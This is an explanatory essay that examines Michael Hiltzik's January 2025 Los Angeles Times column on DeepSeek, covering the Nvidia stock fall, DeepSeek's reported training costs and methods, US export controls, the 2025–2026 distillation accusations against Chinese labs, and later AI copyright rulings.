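# Michael Hiltzik on DeepSeek and the January 2025 fall in AI stocks

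## The fall in AI stocks and Hiltzik's column about it

In January 2025, cheap and capable models from DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence lab, set off a steep fall in American technology shares. Nvidia, the main maker of the chips that AI runs on, lost close to $600 billion in market value on January 27. Three days later, Michael Hiltzik, a business columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, argued in *OpenAI accuses China of stealing its content* that American AI firms had wasted a great deal of money and that the fall was overdue. He also took some pleasure in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accusing DeepSeek of much the same thing that authors accuse OpenAI of.

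Hiltzik has written for the Los Angeles Times for more than 40 years, according to his author page, *Michael Hiltzik*. He shared the 1999 Pulitzer Prize with his colleague Chuck Philips for articles exposing corruption in the entertainment industry. He still distrusted the AI industry's claims about its products in the fall of 2026, when he rejected, in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the idea that AI systems might wipe out humanity by themselves.

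### DeepSeek and its two models

DeepSeek is a research lab in Hangzhou. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016, according to IBM's explainer *DeepSeek*. In *Deep Impact*, the AI critic Ed Zitron dates the spin-off to 2023 and puts the fund's assets at $5.5 billion.

The lab makes language models, programs that produce text one fragment (or "token") at a time. To train one, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through it and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts the text well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both repeat the same kind of arithmetic on a huge scale, and graphics processing units (GPUs) do this much faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia invented the GPU in 1999 for video games. Demand from AI developers raised its quarterly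 revenue from about $6 billion in early 2023 to $35 billion in the three months through October 2024, according to *Nvidia faces a reckoning as Chinese upstart raises questions* (Choe and Parvini, 2025).

DeepSeek (2024) announced its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, on December 26, 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found it about as good as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading American models. The report also gave the training cost that later became famous, just under $5.6 million, which excludes all earlier research.

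DeepSeek-R1 followed on January 20, 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3's base version and described the method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers began with questions that have checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. They had the model attempt each question 16 times, scored each attempt against the group's average, and adjusted the model toward the better attempts, without showing it how to reason. In a preliminary version called R1-Zero, this raised accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer as training went on, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1.

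DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as on par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. By Zitron's comparison, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Both V3 and R1 are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. R1's license also allows commercial use, so a customer who wanted something like o1 no longer had to buy it from OpenAI, or even from DeepSeek.

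### January 27, 2025

The stock market did not react to R1 at once. On January 22, two days after the model's release, American AI stocks rose sharply on President Trump's announcement of Stargate, a private plan to put $500 billion into AI infrastructure. That week Nvidia overtook Apple as the world's most valuable listed company, according to *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, a CNBC report published by NBC DFW. Over the following weekend, excitement about DeepSeek spread well beyond specialists, and its app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

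On Monday, January 27, investors sold AI stocks, fearing that if a lab could build a first-rate model with far less computing power, the industry might need fewer chips, fewer data centers and less electricity than share prices reflected. Nvidia's share price fell by $24.20, or 17%, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025), a Reuters report in The Kathmandu Post. Nvidia had roughly 24.5 billion shares, so its market value fell by $593 billion. Choe and Parvini of the Associated Press put the loss at $595 billion, and a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore put it at $589 billion.

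By any of these counts, it was the largest one-day loss for a company in American stock market history up to then. Nvidia had also set the previous record, losing $279 billion in a day in September 2024. Before that, the record was Meta's one-day loss of $232 billion in 2022.

The table's closing figures for the S&P 500 and the Dow come from Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025), and its other closing figures come from The Kathmandu Post. The mid-afternoon figure for TSMC comes from McKenna's *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (2025).

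| Company or index | Connection with AI | Change on January 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | GPUs | −17% |
| Broadcom | Other AI chips | −17.4% |
| TSMC (US-listed shares) | Manufactures chips for Nvidia and others | More than −15%, mid-afternoon |
| Oracle | Data centers; partner in Stargate | −13.8% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Alphabet | Builds and runs AI models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Major investor in OpenAI | −2.1% |
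| Nasdaq composite | Index heavy in technology | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | Index of 500 large companies | −1.5% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | Index of 30 large companies | +0.7% |

The heaviest losses fell on companies that sell chips and power to the AI industry. Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy both, fell much less, and much of the market outside AI held up, which is why the Dow rose. Nvidia is so large that its fall pulled down the broader indexes. It made up nearly 6% of the S&P 500, so a 17% fall in its shares accounts for about one percentage point of the index's 1.5% loss. Some analysts thought from the start that the fear was misplaced, and Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 9% on Tuesday.

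### The column, in its own order

Hiltzik opens with the fall in the market. He correctly reports that Nvidia fell 17%, losing nearly $600 billion in market value, that the Nasdaq fell about 3%, and that the previous record for a company's one-day loss was $279 billion.

R1 came out a week before the crash, but Hiltzik's first sentence places the "unveiling" of DeepSeek's bot on the Monday of the crash itself. The Reuters report in The Kathmandu Post makes a similar mistake, dating V3 to January 10, about two weeks late. Hiltzik's error matters because he goes on to write of DeepSeek's "revelation" causing an "earthquake", which suggests that the market fell as soon as the model appeared. Investors had had R1 for a week, and V3 with its cost figure for a month, and in that time they had bid Nvidia up to become the world's most valuable company. The release alone therefore can't explain the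 crash. Something changed over the weekend, and the app's sudden popularity seems a likelier trigger than anything in DeepSeek's papers. The column also never mentions V3, so a reader would naturally assume that the $5.6 million figure was for R1.

After a one-sentence comparison with Sputnik, Hiltzik turns to OpenAI's complaint, the subject of his headline. An OpenAI spokesperson told him by email that the company was looking into signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Hiltzik compares this complaint with the lawsuits in which authors, artists and the *New York Times* accuse OpenAI and other developers of training on their work without permission. He notes that the lawsuits are over copyright, while OpenAI's complaint rests on its terms of service, which forbid customers to use distillation to build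 a competing product.

The column's original reporting is in this part. Hiltzik asked OpenAI whether it was accusing DeepSeek of what others accuse OpenAI of, and got no answer. Microsoft told him it had nothing to share, and DeepSeek did not respond. Others had already pointed out the irony, and Hiltzik quotes one of them, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry. Marcus had written in *BREAKING NEWS from the Financial Times* that OpenAI "may well have done analogous things" to YouTube, the *New York Times* and countless artists, and added, "Karma is a bitch." Zitron had made the same point in ruder language.

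Hiltzik then writes that American AI developers built their business on absorbing almost unlimited capital, energy and chips. He quotes Zitron on "a bacchanalia of spending" by companies that never seemed to consider an alternative, but leaves out the start of the sentence, which calls those companies fat, happy and lazy. Hiltzik goes on to argue in his own voice that the firms had no incentive to look for a cheaper method because money, energy and chips were so abundant. This economic thesis is largely borrowed from Zitron, who makes it his central argument. Zitron's essay compares someone living on $1,500 a month, who has to make every dollar count, with someone who has $150,000 a month and instructions to spend it. DeepSeek was in the first position because American export rules kept the best chips out of China, and OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were in the second. Hiltzik puts the idea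 more politely, and since it comes straight after the quotation, a reader may well take it as a continuation of Zitron's point.

Hiltzik then says that DeepSeek "seemed" to reach the same goals at less than a fiftieth of the cost, but he gives no source for the fraction. Gary Marcus had used nearly the same fraction for V3 in an article excerpted on his Spectator contributor page, though Hiltzik could have found it elsewhere that week.

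Hiltzik uses the claim that DeepSeek cost $5.6 million to develop, but immediately calls it "misleading at best", since the figure covers training and not the years of research before it. He adds that a hedge fund had put an unknown amount into DeepSeek. He also says that DeepSeek used older chips because the Biden administration had barred the export of better ones, and that this may have forced its engineers to find workarounds. These cautions are sound, but they weaken his conclusion more than he acknowledges. If nobody outside the company knows what DeepSeek spent, then a comparison with DeepSeek can't show how much money the Americans wasted, only that they probably wasted some.

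Unlike Zitron, Hiltzik then concedes that the shock might do American industry good, since investors could press firms to do more with less and lower costs could bring in business customers. People on Wall Street were saying similar things that week. He immediately qualifies the concession, writing that almost no one had yet found a use for AI tools that they couldn't manage more cheaply without them, and that DeepSeek had not fixed the tools' tendency to make things up (their "hallucinations"). Marcus also says that R1 leaves hallucinations unsolved, in *DeepSeek r1 is not smarter than earlier models, just trained more cheaply*. Hiltzik does not cite him for this, and the observation was common by then.

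Hiltzik ends the column by arguing that the DeepSeek episode exposed the scale of the AI industry's waste and that the reckoning of January 27 was "well overdue". A second reckoning, over whether AI can do what its promoters say, was still to come. His judgment of the crash is the most original part of the column, though Zitron had already imagined investors asking whether the industry had just wasted $200 billion. Zitron also guessed that investors would give up on generative AI altogether, which is more definite than anything Hiltzik predicts.

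### Was it a Sputnik moment?

The comparison with Sputnik was common that week. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as McKenna reported on the day of the crash, and President Trump spoke of a wake-up call. Hiltzik makes the comparison briefly, writing that the reaction to DeepSeek resembled the shock to the American aerospace industry and government in 1957, when the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit while American rockets were still exploding on the launchpad.

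The writer Kenan Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, rejected the analogy a few days later, without mentioning Hiltzik. Sputnik was the first satellite, but Malik argued that R1 was no technical advance on existing models. He said it was no faster or cleverer than ChatGPT or Claude, and just as unreliable. He cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30% of the time and gave no answer 53% of the time, against averages of 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. (DeepSeek's rate of false claims was lower only because it answered fewer questions. Of those it did answer, it got about 64% wrong, against 51% for the others.) Malik argued that DeepSeek had changed the economics of AI. He thought the panic owed much to the lab's nationality, and that the same model from an American university would have won praise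 without the global uproar.

Most of this objection doesn't apply to Hiltzik, who compares the two reactions and doesn't say whether the two machines were equally new. He and Malik more or less agree about the reactions, since Malik thinks the analogy reveals "American neuroses" and Hiltzik is describing a bout of national anxiety. The objection has some force against one phrase just before the comparison, where Hiltzik mentions the worry that China had "outpaced" American companies, because DeepSeek itself claimed only to have matched o1. But he reports this as other people's worry, and says in the same sentence that DeepSeek "seems" to have reached the American level.

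Another problem with the analogy is that the United States responded to Sputnik in 1957 by spending far more, while Hiltzik goes on to argue that the American AI industry had already spent too much. Malik recounts that the fear Sputnik caused led Washington to reshape its space program and eventually to fund the Apollo missions.

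## What DeepSeek's costs implied about American spending and chips

Hiltzik argues that much of what American AI firms had spent was unnecessary. In his account, they had abundant resources and so no reason to economize, while DeepSeek found cheaper methods because it was short of the best chips.

Zitron makes the point about incentives more carefully in one respect, because he assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic both had people working on efficiency. He mentions that OpenAI tried and failed in 2023 to deliver a more efficient model to Microsoft. He argues that success mattered little because investors kept funding the companies either way. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that nobody was trying, which his own example contradicts. He also suspects a motive that Hiltzik leaves out, which is that small competitors stayed away as long as everyone believed a good model had to cost hundreds of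 millions of dollars.

Investors call this kind of protection a moat. Hiltzik never uses the word, but the idea helps to explain why a firm might spend freely without being careless. In *China's AI, DeepSeek, could deep-six Silicon Valley*, Olson (2025) describes a private dinner in 2024 where someone asked the head of a leading AI firm whether he had a moat. He answered that nobody else had raised the billions he had. Olson, who doesn't name him, heard the story from another chief executive who was there.

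The belief also has a technical version, the compute moat. In Sullivan's article *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption*, Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, explains that if more computing power reliably makes models better, whoever controls the infrastructure will control much of the market. On that view, companies spent the money hoping to keep rivals out, and DeepSeek was evidence that they had failed. Olson's conclusion is milder than Hiltzik's. She thinks the billions were not entirely wasted, but that the winners will now need efficient methods as well as computing power.

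### Where the $5.6 million comes from

Nobody paid a bill for $5.6 million. DeepSeek's engineers counted the hours that their GPUs spent on training V3 and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2,664,000 GPU hours for the main training on text, 119,000 for extending the length of text that the model can handle, and 5,000 for the final tuning:

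2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. With that many chips, the reported chip hours for the main training work out to about 54 days, which is consistent with the engineers' statement in the same report that it took less than two months.

The same paragraph of the report says the sum leaves out earlier research and "ablation experiments", trial runs in which engineers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. Because the sum is the cost of renting chips by the hour, it also leaves out staff and the purchase of the chips. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in Fortune (2025), concluded that a $6 million run can produce a model of this quality only if the lab has already spent hundreds of millions on research and has access to much larger clusters of chips.

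Some people suspected that the figure was false. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed DeepSeek secretly had access to 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips. But a lab can own a large stock of chips and still use only 2,048 of them for a final run, so the reported training cost could be accurate even if Wang was right. The research group Epoch AI examined the charge that DeepSeek had misreported the cost and found it implausible.

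Hiltzik deserves credit for calling the $5.6 million claim "misleading at best" when many others were repeating it without a caveat. But he is a little unfair to DeepSeek when he describes the figure as the company's claim about what it cost to develop the tool, because DeepSeek had said plainly that it covered only the official training run.

DeepSeek first disclosed the separate cost of training R1, the subject of the column, in September 2025, alongside a paper in *Nature* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* breaks down this cost. The engineers ran 512 H800s for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for another 80 hours to train R1, and used about 5,000 GPU hours to prepare data. At $2 per GPU hour, the total was $294,000.

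That amount covers only turning V3's base model into a reasoning model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out, though some headlines presented it as the whole price of R1. Adding it to the earlier sum gives about $5.9 million. Counting training runs alone, Hiltzik's figure was therefore only about 5% too low for R1.

### "Less than 1/50th the cost"

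The claim that V3's training cost a fiftieth of an American model's is a bigger problem. It implies that the American model cost about $280 million to train, but published figures for the models that people compared with V3 are much lower. Zitron gives one for GPT-4o, and *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic survey of language models, gives one for the older GPT-4. GZERO Media repeats a *New York Times* comparison with Meta. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gives a figure for his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but declines to be exact.

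| American model | Reported training cost | V3's cost as a fraction of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (Zitron) | About $100 million | About 1/18 |
| GPT-4 (*LLMs4All*) | $50–100 million | 1/9 to 1/18 |
| Meta's model (GZERO Media) | About ten times DeepSeek's | About 1/10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Amodei) | "A few" tens of millions | About 1/5, if the cost was $30 million |

These numbers are rough, and the firms may not all count the same things, but none is close to $280 million. V3 was much cheaper to train than its American rivals, probably by a factor of 5 to 18.

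The fraction may come from Marcus or Zitron, both of whom Hiltzik quotes. Marcus (2025), in *China just redefined the global AI race*, wrote that V3 had needed "only roughly 1/50th of the training costs of previous models", without saying which models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, repeats the figure, citing only Marcus. Zitron wrote that V3 was "53 times cheaper to run" on DeepSeek's own cloud service, which refers to the price of using the model.

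Hiltzik's "less than" fits Zitron's 53 better than Marcus's "roughly", but his meaning fits Marcus, since he next discusses the cost of development. The column doesn't show where he got the number. If he took it from Zitron, he presented a price for using the model as the cost of building it.

The fraction isn't very accurate as a comparison of prices either. By the prices Zitron lists, V3 was about 36 times cheaper than GPT-4o for input and 9 times cheaper for output. R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1 for both, while Baker's estimate of 93% less makes it only 14 times cheaper. Prices also don't reveal costs, because a company can sell below cost to win customers. Zitron admits that he doesn't know whether DeepSeek was doing so.

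### How DeepSeek saved computation

In an ordinary language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts", in which much of the network is divided into many small sub-networks, called experts. A router chooses eight of them for each token, alongside shared experts that process every token, so the model uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. The router can easily end up sending too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Engineers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's chance of selection slightly after each training step, lowering it for busy experts and raising it for idle ones.

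V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. This saves memory and can in theory double the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can spoil the precision of all those scaled along with it. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, and used higher precision to add up partial results and to run the most sensitive parts of the model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the training error in trials on two smaller models stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

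DeepSeek did not invent the mixture of experts. Mercer and colleagues trace its use in this kind of model back to GShard, a 2020 translation system from Google, and Zitron notes that GPT-4o uses a similar technique. This weakens the claim that American firms had no incentive to look for cheaper methods, since Google had published work on DeepSeek's main method more than four years earlier. DeepSeek took the method further than others had and combined it with 8-bit training on a very large scale. That is a real achievement, but a narrower one than Hiltzik's column implies.

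### Did the export limits force DeepSeek to be efficient?

Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 American export rules, which barred the H100. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, which matters a great deal for a mixture-of-experts model because the experts are on different machines and tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek's engineers found that their chips would spend about as much time communicating as computing. They developed a scheduling method that does both at once, limited each token to four machines, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Zitron quotes at length, thinks such extreme tuning only makes sense on H800s.

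Hiltzik says only that the export limits "may have forced" the Chinese engineers to find workarounds, but others make stronger claims. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, and Kahn quotes the law professor Angela Zhang, who called China's gains in efficiency a direct response to the controls.

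Amodei disagrees that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, arguing that the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. He cites reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s, worth about $1 billion. He guesses that the major American labs had two or three times as many. Zitron's essay gives the same reported total for DeepSeek but puts the leading American labs at more than 500,000 GPUs each, which would mean DeepSeek had less than a tenth as many as each of them. Amodei has a stake in the answer, since he was campaigning for stricter controls and his company competes with DeepSeek.

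The technical report supports a position between the two. Eight-bit arithmetic and a mixture of experts save money on any chip, so a lab with unlimited H100s would have had some reason to use them. The elaborate management of traffic between chips is what one would expect from engineers limited to H800s. Hiltzik's cautious "may have" is about right for the traffic management, but his explanation doesn't account for all of DeepSeek's savings.

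### Amodei's reply on costs

Amodei also denies that V3's low cost was a surprise. Researchers constantly find ways to get the same performance from less computation, and he guesses that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He thinks V3 is somewhat worse than Sonnet, so he halves the expected cost again. A model of V3's quality would therefore be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as the American models.

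Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost "a few" tens of millions, V3 was on trend or a little behind it. If the right comparison is GPT-4o at $100 million, V3 cost less than half what the trend predicts. So Amodei's conclusion depends on which American model one picks and on a rate of decline that he offers as a guess.

Amodei's argument about what labs do with their savings is a stronger objection to Hiltzik. In his example, a $10 million model can do 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model can do 60%. An improvement that halves costs lets a lab reach 40% for $5 million. But the lab can also spend the same $100 million as before and get a better model than it had planned, and Amodei says labs do this because the better model is worth so much more. If he is right, budgets rise even as methods get cheaper, and a large budget doesn't show that a lab has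 ignored efficiency. He points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. That seems unlikely to have happened in an industry with no incentive to cut costs.

This is a better answer to Hiltzik's claim about incentives than to his claim about waste. Spending the savings on a stronger model makes sense only if that model is worth the money, and Hiltzik doubts that it is. He thinks some of the technical problems may have no solution at any price. Amodei assumes the model is worth it, understandably, since he raises billions of dollars on that assumption.

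### The gap and the chip shortage in late 2026

In January 2025 Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. In November 2026 the gap was similar. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, partly because of export controls. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash still kept memory use and running costs low, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, but the leading proprietary models were far more capable and less prone to hallucination.

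A lead of several months offers little protection, and it has not stopped Chinese labs from following closely and giving their models away. But DeepSeek still needs chips. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese labs were coping with too little computing power, reported that users of DeepSeek's website and app ran into limits on their conversations from November 15, 2026. The Russian technology site CNews attributed the limits to the same shortage and added that users could no longer continue a conversation after leaving it for more than seven days. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reported that non-paying users also complained of daily caps.

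This is a shortage of chips for inference, which the $5.6 million did not cover. A lab can train a model cheaply and still need a huge number of chips once millions of people use it. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a similar point on a podcast just before the January 2025 crash. Kahn quotes him as saying that every lab would rather have more computing power, for experiments and running its models as well as training.

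China's richest technology firms were also short of chips, and money was not their main obstacle. Tencent's capital spending in the first three quarters of 2026 was 166.1 billion yuan, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined, the 21st Century Business Herald (2026) reported. But Tencent's president said the company could neither rent nor build enough computing capacity, so the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer.

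On November 16, the day after DeepSeek's limits appeared, the United States announced rules to stop overseas data centers with advanced chips from serving companies based in China. The rules came too late to cause DeepSeek's shortage but will probably make it worse. In *Jensen Huang is back*, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) expected the rules to slow the development of Chinese models and reported that Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays. Alibaba's chief executive expected computing power to stay scarce for another two years.

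## The accusation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models

DeepSeek's engineering may not explain all of its savings. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also used OpenAI's models to develop R1, which would mean that OpenAI had indirectly paid for part of it. Hiltzik was more interested in the irony of this accusation than in whether it was true.

### How distillation works

A developer sends a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, to a strong model (the "teacher"), discards the bad answers, and trains another model (the "student") to give answers similar to the rest. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI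 model, and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's models. The teacher can also score the student's attempts so that the developer can adjust the student toward the better ones.

Hiltzik describes distillation as an alternative to training on the huge body of text that the first model learned from. This is slightly misleading, because a student model can't learn much from a few thousand answers unless earlier training has given it a language and many facts. Alibaba's model had already been through ordinary training, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A model gets its broad knowledge from scraped books and articles, while a teacher model's answers show it how to do particular tasks the developer chooses.

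Distillation is a standard technique. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading labs routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions.

### What OpenAI told Hiltzik

OpenAI's email to Hiltzik was much weaker than his headline. OpenAI accused Chinese companies, not China, of "actively working" to replicate advanced American models, and it had not concluded whether DeepSeek copied its models.

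Hiltzik explains that AI firms earn money from customers who distill their models, and forbid distillation only when it is used to build competing products.

The public evidence was thin at the time. In *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, Sherman (2025) recounts a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft had identified people possibly linked to DeepSeek extracting data through OpenAI's programming interface. Just Security dates these observations to 2024, before R1 came out. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. Sherman thought Sacks might be right but wanted more evidence, because everyone involved had reasons to present DeepSeek's success as a violation of the rules.

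### DeepSeek's account of its training data

In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers addressed whether they had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Scientific American reports that they clarified what kinds of data they had used after reviewers of their *Nature* paper commented on it. In the updated version of *DeepSeek-R1*, they write that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They say they did not intentionally add such answers in the final phase of its training. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports the same caveat from the *Nature* version.

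The denial is plausible, because by 2024 people had posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web, and any lab that scraped the web would have collected some. But it covers only the base model, so it doesn't settle what DeepSeek used in later stages.

The published method is some evidence against the accusation as it applies to R1's reasoning. R1-Zero improved by trial and error on questions with checkable answers, and the researchers then used its successful solutions as starting material for R1. A lab that worked this way wouldn't need o1's answers, though it could still have used some. Yusuf Mahmood stated flatly in written testimony to a House committee that DeepSeek had carried out a "distillation attack" to create R1, and added that DeepSeek itself had described using external data. If he meant the passage about web pages, it doesn't support his claim.

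### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI made its complaint much more firmly in a memo to the same House committee on February 12, 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026), in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*. According to further quotations in The News, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached American models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The memo was largely about R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

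Anthropic followed on February 23, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of the exchanges, or about 1%, but Anthropic said these were well chosen. DeepSeek allegedly used some to have Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. It allegedly used others to have Claude grade answers or reply to politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy a censor. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

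According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic later attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, about 80 times the February figure, and more than 151 million to Alibaba over three months. On September 8, three American security agencies named DeepSeek and five other Chinese firms in an advisory, alleging that such campaigns went back to at least late 2024. DeepSeek released V3 at about that time. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

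China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and complained of a "clear double standard" (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from them. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, AsiaOne reported, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American labs also have an interest in the matter, and Anthropic, for instance, uses its findings to argue for export controls. Still, two labs and three government agencies have now made detailed allegations. OpenAI's general complaint looks much stronger than it did when Hiltzik wrote, but the charge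 that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models to make R1 remains unproven.

### The comparison with authors

Hiltzik asks whether "poetic justice" is at play, but adds that OpenAI's complaint falls into "a somewhat different category" from the authors' lawsuits.

Hiltzik is an author himself, and he had disclosed elsewhere that a collection of books used to train Meta's model included his work, but he doesn't repeat the disclosure in this column. This doesn't affect whether the comparison is sound, but readers might have liked to know that he belongs to one of the groups with a grievance.

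The comparison holds in an important respect, since both complaints are about a company that used what someone else had produced, without consent, to build a product that might compete with the original. OpenAI may also have broken the same kind of rule it invokes against DeepSeek. Sherman notes that it allegedly transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and says some of its data-gathering methods directly violated other companies' terms of service. Stephens, in *The Height of Hypocrisy! OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of Stealing its Content*, makes a similar point about paywalls. Hiltzik contrasts a dispute over terms of service with a dispute over copyright, so he leaves out this argument, which would have helped him.

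The comparison is much weaker legally. Copyright binds everyone but allows fair use, while terms of service bind only the people who accept them, and fair use is generally no defense for breaking a contract. American copyright also protects only works by human authors, so OpenAI probably couldn't claim copyright in its models' answers. OpenAI can therefore say, without contradicting itself, that anyone may learn from published text and that its customers must keep their agreements. Stephens calls its position "morally if not legally indefensible", which seems a fair way to put the objection.

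Some practical differences favor the authors. Someone who distills a model through a paid account pays for the answers, while an author whose book ends up in a scraped collection usually gets nothing. Other differences favor OpenAI. A chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers can directly replace ChatGPT, but a chatbot less obviously replaces any particular novel. The accusations of 2026 also involve false accounts and disguised traffic, which go beyond ignoring a rule in the terms of service.

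Even if DeepSeek did copy OpenAI's models, that would be poor justice for authors. DeepSeek's researchers trained V3 on web pages and e-books, so they very likely used authors' work without permission too. Hiltzik doesn't mention this.

### What the courts have decided since

In January 2025 most of the authors' lawsuits were unresolved, as Hiltzik wrote. Much of the argument is about whether training is "transformative", meaning it puts the work to a new purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original.

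In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that the training was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. According to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026), Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic's exposure came from the piracy, since the judge had already found the training lawful, so Mills overstates the settlement's significance by treating the sum as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm, but warned that other authors might win with a better case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that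 each decision depended on the facts before the court.

The first appeals court ruling went the other way. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, had infringed the copyright of Thomson Reuters. Ross had trained a competing research tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", a phrase quoted in the title of Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

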